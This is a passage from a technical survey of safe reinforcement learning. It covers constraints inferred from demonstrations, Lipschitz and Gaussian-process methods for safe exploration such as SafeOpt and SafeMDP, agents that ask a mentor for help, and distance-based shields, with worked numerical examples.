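They tested the result with a simulated car whose state was its position and heading. The car had to reach a goal without hitting a circular obstacle of radius 1, while a disturbance such as wind could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its forward speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For a less agile version, both limits were 0.7.

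The car has a base speed of 0.6, so these limits strongly affect how well it can escape. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, faster than the strongest possible wind (about 0.85, along a diagonal), so it can always back away from an obstacle it is facing. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a tailwind of 0.6 pushes it toward the obstacle faster than it can retreat, and it has to turn away in time.

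The researchers trained expert policies that were given the obstacle's location, then collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied starts and goals. The learner received only these demonstrations. For comparison, they computed the true tubes from the cars' equations of motion on a grid of eight million states. The less agile car had both the larger true tube and the larger learned constraint. For both cars, the learned constraint looked similar to the true tube.

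This similarity is the main evidence that the result holds outside the ideal case. The paper also gives accuracy scores averaged over three training runs, but their caption describes a comparison with the obstacle itself, which would not test whether the learner had found the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the expert rarely visited. More demonstrations would have taken much more computation, because the method trains a complete policy for every combination of start and goal.

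The agile car also suggests why earlier research could overlook the difference between the tube and the obstacle. Its tube is barely larger than the obstacle, so a learner that recovers the tube appears to have recovered the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues say such agile systems are common in this field. In earlier work, Anwar and colleagues reported that learned constraints transfer to agents with different bodies, which is compatible with the later result if all those agents could stop or turn almost instantly.

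### Using one car's constraint on another

For the car that supplied the demonstrations, the tube is more useful than the obstacle's outline because a shield can act on it without planning ahead. Yang and Sibai (2025) build on this in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, using an inferred constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe and then training a shield on the labels. In four simulated systems, this shield outperformed two earlier methods and did about as well as a shield trained on the true labels.

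A different car has a different tube. Qadri and colleagues analyze what happens when a new policy must stay out of the old car's tube for the whole of every run, so that it has to plan with its own dynamics. The outcome changes if a shield checks only whether the current state is forbidden and lets the car continue until the last permitted moment:

| Demonstrations from | Constraint used for | New policy plans ahead | Shield checks only the current state |
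|---|---|---|---|
| A clumsy car | A nimble car | Too wide | Too wide |
| A car agile enough to avoid any crash | A less agile car | About right | Too tight |
| A moderately agile car | A clumsy car | Too wide | Too tight |

In the corridor, a runner needs six cells to stop. A walker with the runner's constraint avoids cells 84 to 87, even though it could cross them safely.

In the second row, the expert can stop instantly. Its constraint correctly covers only the lava, so it doesn't account for how far a runner slides. This is enough for a runner that plans ahead, because it can work out that it must brake by cell 83. A runner whose shield checks only the current cell may not start braking until cell 89 and then stops on cell 95, deep in the lava.

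In the third row, a runner plans with a walker's constraint, which starts at cell 88 and records only position. The runner treats cell 88 as lava and brakes by cell 81, although braking on cell 83 would be enough, because the constraint already includes the walker's stopping distance and the runner adds its own. If the shield checks only the current cell, the same constraint is too tight, as it was for the walker that learned to run.

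Planning ahead therefore protects a less agile car, but it cannot recover the space that an overly wide constraint takes away. Sometimes no policy can both satisfy the constraint and complete the task. If two trees stand close together, a clumsy car's tubes around them may overlap and close a gap that a nimble car could drive through. If that gap is the only route to the goal, the nimble car cannot reach it without violating the constraint.

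### What the expert never visited

Gaps in the demonstrations tend to widen the constraint even when the car stays the same. The learner explores places the expert did not visit, and the classifier treats the difference as evidence of danger. Yang and Sibai describe a related problem with experts who leave the expected route for reasons unrelated to safety. The safe states these experts skip become part of the forbidden set.

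Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, measured how much ambiguity remains and how much of it a learner can remove. Each safe demonstration shows that all the cells it crosses are allowed. If the expert's route is the most efficient safe one, any more efficient route to the same goal must break an unknown rule by crossing at least one forbidden cell. The learner can compute such routes without anyone having to follow them.

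Their smallest test was a grid of 5 × 5 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. With 25 cells that may each be safe or forbidden, there are about 33.6 million candidate constraints. The demonstrations and the generated routes reduced them as follows:

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates left, demonstrations only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Candidates left, with generated unsafe routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

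The four demonstrations together cross 17 cells. Each of the other eight could be safe or forbidden, which gives 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, candidates. The more efficient routes reduce these to three. Six cells are forbidden in all three candidates, and at least one of the remaining two must be forbidden as well. No task on this grid has a more efficient route that passes through only one of those two cells, so further demonstrations of this kind cannot determine which of the two are forbidden.

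A learner still has to decide whether to forbid the last two cells. If it forbids both, it gives up at most one safe cell. If it forbids only the six cells it is certain about, it permits at least one dangerous cell. Showing that a particular cell is safe takes a demonstration, because generated routes can show only that something is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues also prove that a learner can identify with certainty only an outer layer of the forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the agent can move in one time step. The learner can conclude that a particular state makes a route unsafe only if every other state on the route is known to be safe, so that state must be within one step of a safe one. How much of this layer the learner can identify depends on what the expert was minimizing. If the expert minimizes distance and drives in a straight line, no shorter route exists, and the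 learner gets no new information about what lies on either side.

In a test with a simulated car, the method also marked a patch of safe ground beside the obstacle as forbidden. No demonstration covered this patch, but some of the generated shortcuts crossed it on their way through the obstacle. The method had only the information that each shortcut was unsafe somewhere, so it attributed part of the violation to the patch.

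Human drivers do not always take the best route, so for demonstrations from a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a generated route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human's. They lowered the probability steadily from one at 90% to zero at 100%, so a route at 95% had a 50% chance of being unsafe.

The original method divides the space into cells and requires a known model of the car's dynamics, which limits it to simple systems. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) replaces both with neural networks. The new method learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, uses it to simulate small changes to the expert's actions, and treats the changes that would have earned more reward as probable violations.

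The evaluation in four simulated mazes compared the learned forbidden areas with the true ones by dividing the area they share by the total area covered by either. This overlap averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for an earlier method that also used data from possibly unsafe behavior. For every method, the comparison treated the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden. The overlap therefore measures how well each method locates the forbidden areas, but not whether it would make them too large or too small if it set its own threshold.

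The constraints' effect on behavior is better evidence of their width. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints violated the true constraints 35% to 97% less than policies trained with the earlier method. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps in every 1,000, while the average reward rose from 2,265 to 2,449. For another, violations fell from 88 to 3, but the reward also dropped by a tenth. The method still depends on how much of the state space the demonstrations cover, because the simulated alternatives lead away from the demonstrations, where its model of the dynamics is least reliable.

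### Carrying a constraint over to new tasks

Demonstrations of a single task give a learner little information about which other states are safe. Kim and colleagues found this problem in a simulated maze that a four-legged robot had to cross. The robot could pass through walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. They used expert demonstrations of ten tasks with different starts and goals. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, while a network trained on all ten approximately recovered the real walls.

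The researchers had to combine the data from all ten tasks before training. When they trained a separate network for each task and then averaged the ten results, or took the highest danger score for each cell, the map was not usable. Each network was trained on only one route, so it marked cells as dangerous that experts had crossed in other tasks.

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a learned constraint will work for new tasks, assuming the dynamics and the true constraint stay the same.

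The stronger condition identifies the constraint exactly, so the inferred constraint holds for any task. It requires as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. Each expert must also be optimal and limited by the constraint, meaning that breaking it would earn more reward. Even a grid of 100 cells with four actions per cell would need 400 such policies.

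The weaker condition is that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The number of tasks needed then grows in proportion to

$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where |*F<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of candidate constraints, *T* the length of a run, ε the permitted error in estimating how well a constraint works, and δ the probability of exceeding that error. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, whereas doubling the number of candidates adds comparatively few. The guarantee covers the average over all tasks, so a policy could do badly on a rare kind of task and still satisfy it. A kitchen robot that learned from a thousand breakfasts has no guarantee for its first dinner party.

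With too few demonstrations, the learner can still adjust its caution to the evidence. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, which is the intended probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. The method compares a possible trajectory with the demonstrations and produces a probability distribution for how safe the trajectory is. It then uses a low percentile of that distribution, such as the tenth for a confidence level of 90%.

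Suppose the comparison yields the equivalent of nine observations that a trajectory is safe and none that it is unsafe. The trajectory's safety rating is then 0.93 at a confidence level of 50%, but only 0.79 at 90%. With 99 such observations, the rating at 90% confidence rises to 0.98. More evidence of safety therefore loosens the constraint at the same confidence level.

In experiments with 150 demonstrations of a simulated walking robot, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With the level fixed at 80%, going from 100 to 300 demonstrations increased the reward, and the violation rate still ended below 20%. A user whose policy earns too little reward at the required confidence level can therefore collect more demonstrations. At a confidence level of 70%, the method met its target of keeping violations below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks,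 but missed it in the fifth, which involved balancing a pendulum.

### Separating the hazard from the car

None of these methods removes the car's own limits from the constraint. Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too. The intersection may contain far fewer other states than a single tube does, particularly if the machines have different weaknesses. A car with good brakes and poor steering gets into trouble in different states from one with poor brakes and good steering. If all the machines are slow to stop, the intersection will still include a margin that a machine with better brakes does not need.

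Qadri and colleagues leave this idea for future work. If one set of demonstrations misses a safe area, the other constraints can correct the mistake, but any part of the obstacle that one classifier wrongly permits is also permitted by the combined constraint, even if every other classifier forbids it. The failed combinations in the maze experiment do not settle whether the proposal would work, because Kim and colleagues tried the average and the maximum of the danger scores but not the minimum, which this proposal would use.

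Another suggestion is to learn the constraint from features of the environment that do not depend on the machine. Chou and colleagues had already done something similar with a simulated robot on hilly ground, where slopes of 0.05 or more would make it slip. The learner received the steepness at each point instead of the position, and it recovered the limit exactly from a single safe demonstration. The same robot could apply that limit to new hills, but the limit would be too strict for a robot with better grip, which could climb steeper slopes.

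## Extending permission outward from points known to be safe

A constraint inferred from demonstrations tends to forbid whatever the expert never visited. Some methods deliberately start with a similar ban that is much too broad. They permit only a few points already known to be safe, then gradually permit more as measurements come in. The faster danger can increase from one point to the next, the less the permitted region can safely grow after each measurement.

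### How far one measurement reaches

A Lipschitz constant is a cap on how fast a quantity can change with distance. Here the quantity is the safety margin *f(x)*, which measures how much room a point *x* has before it breaks a safety limit and falls below zero at unsafe points. With a constant *L*, any two points satisfy

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \, d(x, x')$$

where *d* is the distance between them. Suppose a robot measures a margin of 6 and *L* is 2. The margin can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below zero within a distance of 3. The measurement therefore certifies every point within a radius of 3, which is the margin divided by the constant.

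If the true constant is 2 but the designers assume something else, the radius changes as follows:

| Assumed constant | Certified radius | Lowest possible margin at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 |

Assuming a constant of 1 may make the prohibition too narrow, because some points between 3 and 6 units away could be unsafe. Assuming 6 makes it too wide, because it forbids safe points between 1 and 3 units away. The first mistake does no harm if the margin falls slowly in the direction the robot takes, because the constant is only an upper limit on how fast the margin can change.

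Overestimating the constant often slows the robot without shrinking the area it can eventually reach, because it can move to the edge of the certified area and measure again. On a grid, however, an overestimate can stop the robot altogether. If neighboring points are 1 unit apart and the robot measures a margin of 5, an assumed constant of 6 certifies a radius of 0.83, which reaches no neighbor. The true constant of 2 would guarantee a margin of at least 3 at each neighbor. A single cliff can cause this problem everywhere, because one constant has to cover the steepest place in the whole space.

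The method also needs a graded measure of danger. The walker in the lava corridor recorded only that cells 0 to 60 were safe, so their margins could be as low as zero. With a margin of zero, the method can't certify any new cells, whatever the constant.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the best setting of a system, such as the electrodes that stimulate an injured spinal cord, without trying any setting whose result falls below a threshold *h*. Because the points are settings rather than situations, trying one does not limit which one the algorithm can try next.

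SafeOpt starts from a safe seed, a set of one or more settings that the user already knows to be safe. Each trial returns a noisy measurement. From these measurements, the algorithm estimates the results of untried settings using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The process gives every setting a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near measured settings and grows farther from them. The kernel function determines how quickly a measurement's influence fades with distance.

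From these, SafeOpt calculates a confidence interval for each setting, μ ± √β·σ, where β controls the width. It keeps only the part of the interval that agrees with all the earlier ones, so the bounds can tighten but never loosen. Let ℓ<sub>t</sub>(x) be the lower end of the interval in round *t*. The new safe set is

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' : \ell_t(x) - L\, d(x, x') \ge h\}$$

This is the same calculation as before, with the pessimistic end of the interval in place of an exact measurement. Suppose the settings lie on a line in steps of 0.1, the threshold is 0, the constant is 2, and the seed is setting 0:

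| Setting tried | Lower bound on its result | Safe set now extends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 0.4 | 6.7 |

The steps shrink as the margin does. If noise keeps a gap between the lower bound and the true result, the steps stop short of the true boundary. If results turn bad at setting 7 but good again at 9, the algorithm never reaches 9, because it would have to pass through settings it cannot certify as safe.

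SafeOpt chooses among the safe settings that could turn out to be the best and the "expanders", where a good result would certify new settings as safe. It tries the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues compared it with a version that always picks the safe setting with the highest upper bound. That version sometimes got stuck at a mediocre result because its rule did not favor testing poor settings near the edge of the safe set, even where those were the only way to reach something better.

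The guarantee has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it identifies a setting within ε of the best one that any safe algorithm could reach from the seed with measurements accurate to ε. It does not guarantee the best setting overall. The proof assumes that

- the seed really is safe,
- *L* is a valid Lipschitz constant,
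- the noise has a known limit, and
- the user knows a bound on a second measure of the function's roughness, called its norm.

The proof also requires very wide intervals. It sets β to 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ), where *B* is a bound on the squared norm and γ is how much *t* measurements can reveal about the function. In the tenth round, with δ at 1% and γ at only 1, the interval extends more than 300 standard deviations to each side of the estimate, which is so wide that the algorithm would hardly ever certify anything.

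Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on movie ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries. In the movie test, a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the movie below the average of all ratings. For one user, SafeOpt started with *Return of the Jedi* as its seed and went on to recommend *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above that average. An algorithm with no safety limit recommended more varied movies, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. In both tests, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices.

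The safe set can also grow without a Lipschitz constant. Sui and colleagues note that the algorithm can certify a setting directly if the lower end of that setting's confidence interval is above the threshold. Safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to the flight controllers of small drones, starting from one set of controller parameters that is safe to fly.

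### A safe way there and a safe way back

A robot moving through the world cannot jump to any point it has certified. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted SafeOpt to this case. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the set it may visit only if the state meets three conditions:

- The measurements so far certify it as safe.
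- The agent can reach it in one step from a state it may already visit.
- The agent can get back from it to those states through certified states, in any number of steps.

The last condition deals with dangers that become unavoidable before the agent reaches them. In the lava corridor, SafeMDP would keep a walker from reaching cell 88 at full speed, if the state description included speed. The condition is stricter than avoiding the backward reachable tube. A crater floor where a rover could drive forever without damage, but never climb out, is outside the tube, yet SafeMDP would still keep the rover from entering the crater.

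Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores the whole safely reachable area up to a chosen accuracy and never visits an unsafe state. To find the routes back, the algorithm must be given a model of where each action leads, and the actions must have no random effects. Only the safety of each state or action is unknown at the start.

They tested it on a terrain model of Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 meters with a crater and a hill too steep to climb. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, or about 58 centimeters per meter. The researchers set the limit at 25°, about 47 centimeters per meter. Each strategy ran for 525 measurements or until its first unsafe action:

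| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe action |
| Slope limit, but no route back required | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| Route back required, but no slope limit | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random movement | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |
| SafeMDP without a preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

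SafeMDP's remaining errors were on the cautious side. Some moves near the crater were safe, but the algorithm had too little data to certify them.

This run does not test the theorem, however, because Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious settings than it requires. They fixed β at 2, certified moves from the confidence intervals alone, and tuned the Gaussian process to the terrain. They needed this tuning to explore safely and usefully with measurements a meter apart. The result shows that these settings worked on one map.

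### When the function is rougher than assumed

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of replaced the proven interval width with a rule of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations. They tested the two-standard-deviation interval on 100 artificial functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. On average, the true function fell outside the interval somewhere in 27% of the sets.

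Narrower proven intervals do exist, and Fiedler and colleagues built a version of SafeOpt that uses them. In this version, half the width of the interval is

$$(B + \text{a term for the noise}) \times \sigma$$

where *B* is now a bound on the norm itself and not on its square. The norm is larger for functions that change more rapidly than the kernel suggests. The user has to supply *B* before the first trial. All the test functions had a norm of 10, so the researchers could see what happens when the supplied value is wrong. Each version ran for 20 rounds, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions:

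| | Two standard deviations | *B* = 2.5 (too low) | *B* = 10 (correct) | *B* = 20 (too high) | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a safety violation | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, for the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never got started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

Final performance is the result at the chosen setting, on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best result at any setting. Results vary widely between functions, which the averages don't show. With a norm bound of 2.5, fewer than one run in 100 broke the limit overall, but for one function more than one in eight did. A user with a single machine has only one function and cannot tell in advance how likely its runs are to break the limit.

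With the correct bound, nearly a third of the runs never got started. The interval extends at least ten standard deviations to each side, so its lower end often stays below the threshold even close to the seed. Doubling the bound widens the interval to at least twenty standard deviations to each side, and two thirds of the runs failed to start. The safety guarantee therefore makes the prohibition too wide in many runs, even when all the guarantee's assumptions are true.

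Users also have no good way to find the correct bound. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive a bound from ordinary knowledge about a machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) draws the same conclusion and states that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

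Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. After a measurement *y* at *x*, it certifies every setting *x′* for which

$$y - E - L\, d(x, x') \ge h$$

where *E* is the largest possible measurement error. With a measurement of 6, an error of at most 1, a constant of 2 and a threshold of 0, the certified radius is 2.5. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to try next, but its mistakes can only slow the search down. If *L* and *E* are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting.

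The experiments don't show what happens if *L* is wrong. The researchers calculated it from each true function and added 10%, so LoSBO always had a nearly perfect value. They argue that engineers can judge a maximum rate of change more easily than a norm, which is plausible for a heater or a motor. But LoSBO has no other safeguard if engineers misjudge *L*, and an unsafe setting that enters the safe set stays there because the set only grows.

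An alternative is to estimate the smoothness from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does not require knowing a tight norm bound in advance, since a bound that is too high makes the search overly cautious and one that is too low can lead to unsafe trials. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also estimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for its algorithm. It argues against methods like LoSBO because estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm.

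An estimate of smoothness can only use measurements that were already safe to take. Suppose a robot measures safety margins of 6.0, 5.9 and 5.7 at distances of 0, 1 and 2. The steepest change so far is 0.2 per unit, so the robot would certify another 28 units of ground as safe. If there is a cliff 5 units further on, the robot can't detect it from these measurements. A guarantee based on estimated smoothness therefore also depends on the assumption that the unexplored region resembles the explored one.

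### Asking a mentor

The methods so far need a measurement that shows danger before harm occurs. Without one, an agent that can learn only by trying things has no safe way to begin. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so it risks permanently low reward whether it tries an unknown action or avoids it.

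An agent can avoid this problem by asking someone who knows. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling their human overseer only in unfamiliar states, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) provides a theory of when this works. At each step, the agent sees a situation *x* and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe in that step is μ(*x*, *a*), which the agent never observes. The product of these chances over all steps is the chance of getting through the whole run, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

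To use an answer more than once, the agent has to transfer it to similar situations. The theory assumes what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

where *m(x)* is the mentor's action in situation *x*. In other words, if the agent is in situation *x* and copies what the mentor did in *x′*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most *L* times the distance between the two. With *L* at 0.1, advice from a situation 0.5 away costs at most 5 percentage points. This resembles the Lipschitz condition, but it limits the harm from borrowed advice and not the change in danger from place to place.

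The 2025 paper gives the example of a spot on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 millimeters probably carries about the same cancer risk as one of 3 millimeters, so a doctor's decision about one should work for the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, the assumption could fail for a description that records only size. A better description would place the two spots far apart.

The algorithm in that paper works as follows:

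1. A standard learning method predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent looks up the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

The agent also asks at random now and then to keep improving the predictions. Each stored answer permits one action within a radius of ε, much as a measurement in SafeOpt permits the settings around it. This radius is fixed rather than calculated, so the agent does not need a value for *L*.

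The total expected harm, compared with following the mentor, is at most *L*ε*R*, where *R* is an upper bound on the expected number of wrong predictions. With *L* at 0.1, ε at 0.02 and *R* at 50, the harm is at most 0.1. Halving ε halves this bound, but the agent then has to ask in more places, because the number of answers it needs to cover the space grows in proportion to 1/ε<sup>n</sup>, where *n* is the number of dimensions of the situation. Halving ε can therefore require up to eight times as many of these answers in three dimensions, and up to 1,024 times as many in ten.

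### How often the agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, with a suitable threshold, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as the run gets longer. Over *T* steps, the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup>. The total risk therefore goes to zero, not just the average risk per step. This matters because even at a risk of one in a thousand per step, a catastrophe within 10,000 steps would be almost certain.

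Their theory covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, which an agent could often achieve by doing nothing useful. The 2025 paper extends it to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions compared the agent and the mentor only in the states that the agent reached, so an agent in Hell, where no action is better than any other, counted as performing perfectly.

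The average reward lost per step and the share of steps with a question both shrink roughly in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup>. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, this gives the following shares of steps on which the agent asks:

| Dimensions | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps | Increase in run length that halves the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 64 times |
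| 10 | 53% | 39% | About 4 million times |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | About 10<sup>61</sup> times |

These figures come from an upper bound, so an agent could need fewer questions in practice. But the theory offers little to a robot with a camera, whose images have thousands of dimensions, unless a few features capture everything relevant. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve with time when *n* is large. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of recorded examples so it would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

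### What is impossible without these conditions

Local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the right action can vary without any pattern, every agent that asks a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows *L* and all the situations in advance.

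The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections and independently picks one of two actions as the right one in each, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly dangerous in the middle, so the danger changes slowly enough to satisfy local generalization.

For example, with 10,000 sections, an *L* of 1 and a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times gets answers in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action has an average 0.0025% risk of causing a catastrophe, but after about 450,000 of them the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided one.

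The positive results rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires that the class have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the measure of flexibility that also appears in the theory of intrinsic fear, and that situations not concentrate too heavily on a few points. Together, these conditions limit the number of wrong predictions.

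A learnable policy is not enough by itself either. Without local generalization, a single deviation from the mentor could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that avoiding all mistakes is impossible even for a policy class with finite dimension. Avoiding catastrophe requires limiting both the number of mistakes and the harm each one can do.

Both papers also assume that the agent can measure exactly how far a situation is from those it has asked about. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which does not exist. If a real detector rates a new danger as familiar, the agent acts without asking, and if it rates ordinary situations as new, the mentor gets needless questions. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied such detection widely for image classifiers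 but less for agents. An agent also needs the warning early enough to act on it, which was the difficulty in Kenton and colleagues' CoinRun experiments.

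## Shields that measure distance to remembered states

A shield can search an agent's own record of crashes and successes and classify a new state by the recorded states closest to it, much as an agent with a mentor looks up the most similar situation the mentor has handled. The shield needs no smoothness constant, but it also lacks the guarantee that SafeOpt gets from one. Its boundary between allowed and prohibited states depends on which states are in the record and how it measures distance.

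### Votes among neighbors

The basic method is the nearest-neighbor rule. The shield encodes the current state and the proposed action as a list of numbers, finds the *k* remembered examples with the most similar lists, and permits the action only if enough of those examples were safe.

Suppose a robot drives along a track and every position from 9 meters on is unsafe. It remembers safe visits at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 meters and accidents at 10, 11 and 13 meters. The boundary then depends on the rule as follows:

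| Neighbors consulted | Safe votes needed | Robot blocked beyond | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.5 m | 0.5 m too wide |
| 3 | 1 | 10 m | 1 m too tight |
| 3 | 2 | 8 m | 1 m too wide |
| 3 | 3 | 7 m | 2 m too wide |
| 5 | 2 | Never | No boundary at all |
| 5 | 3 | 8.5 m | 0.5 m too wide |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 m | 3.5 m too wide |

Requiring more safe votes always widens the boundary. If only two of the five votes must be safe, there is no boundary, because the robot remembers only three accidents and any five neighbors must include at least two safe visits.

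The choice of units can also change the shield's decision. Suppose the robot also records its speed, and is now at 8 meters, moving at 0.5 meters per second. Its memory contains a safe visit at 6 meters at the same speed and an accident at 8 meters at 1.5 meters per second. The safe visit is 2 units away and the accident is 1, so a rule that uses only the nearest remembered state blocks the robot. If speed is recorded in kilometers per hour, the accident is 3.6 units away and the safe visit is still 2, so the same rule lets the robot continue.

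### Training the distance to follow danger

A shield that compares raw positions treats two points a centimeter apart as nearly identical, even if a wall between them separates a floor from an open stairwell. An accident in the stairwell can therefore make the shield block the adjacent floor, and safe visits to the floor can make it permit a step into the stairwell. The shield also fails to generalize between similar dangers that are far apart. The tops of two stairwells at opposite ends of a building are equally dangerous, but a fall down one does not lead the shield to block the other.

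Contrastive training replaces the raw distance with a learned one. A network encodes each example, and training compares the encodings in pairs. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, use the loss

$$y\,d^2 + (1-y)\max(0,\; m - d^2)$$

where *d* is the distance between the two encodings, *m* is a margin, and *y* is 1 if both examples are safe or both unsafe and 0 otherwise. With a margin of 1, a pair at distance 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 if the labels match, and training reduces it by pulling the encodings together. If the labels differ, the loss is 0.75, and training pushes the encodings apart until they are 1 apart. The two sides of the wall can then end up far from each other and the two stairwells close together. This works only if the input contains something that tells the floor from the stairwell. No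 training could have recovered the block that was missing from one of the compressions in the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues.

The training also needs labels, and safe ones are hard to get because an action that looks harmless may lead to a crash much later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) avoids safe labels by training a classifier to compare actions from runs that ended badly with actions from all runs. Suppose a particular action in a particular state makes up 3% of the steps in bad runs and 1% of the steps in all runs, and 20% of all steps come from bad runs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this action in this state belongs to a bad run is 0.03 × 0.2 / 0.01, or 60%.

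### A shield that votes on learned distances

Bethell and colleagues' shield, ADVICE, starts with no knowledge of the environment, so the agent first trains for 1,000 episodes without protection. ADVICE labels the first step of each episode and any step that reaches a goal as safe, labels any step into a collision as unsafe, and ignores all other steps. A network then learns to encode these examples, using the contrastive loss and a second loss that measures how well it reconstructs its input. From then on, the shield looks up the five nearest examples to each proposed action and normally requires at least four of them to be safe. If fewer are safe, it substitutes an action that passes the check.

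Labeling only the last step before a collision amounts to a fear radius of one. The shield can warn the agent earlier only if earlier states have encodings similar to the labeled state's.

The shield adjusts the number of safe votes it requires. It requires one more if collisions in the last three episodes were more frequent than the average over the last 25 by more than one standard deviation, and one fewer if they were less frequent by the same margin.

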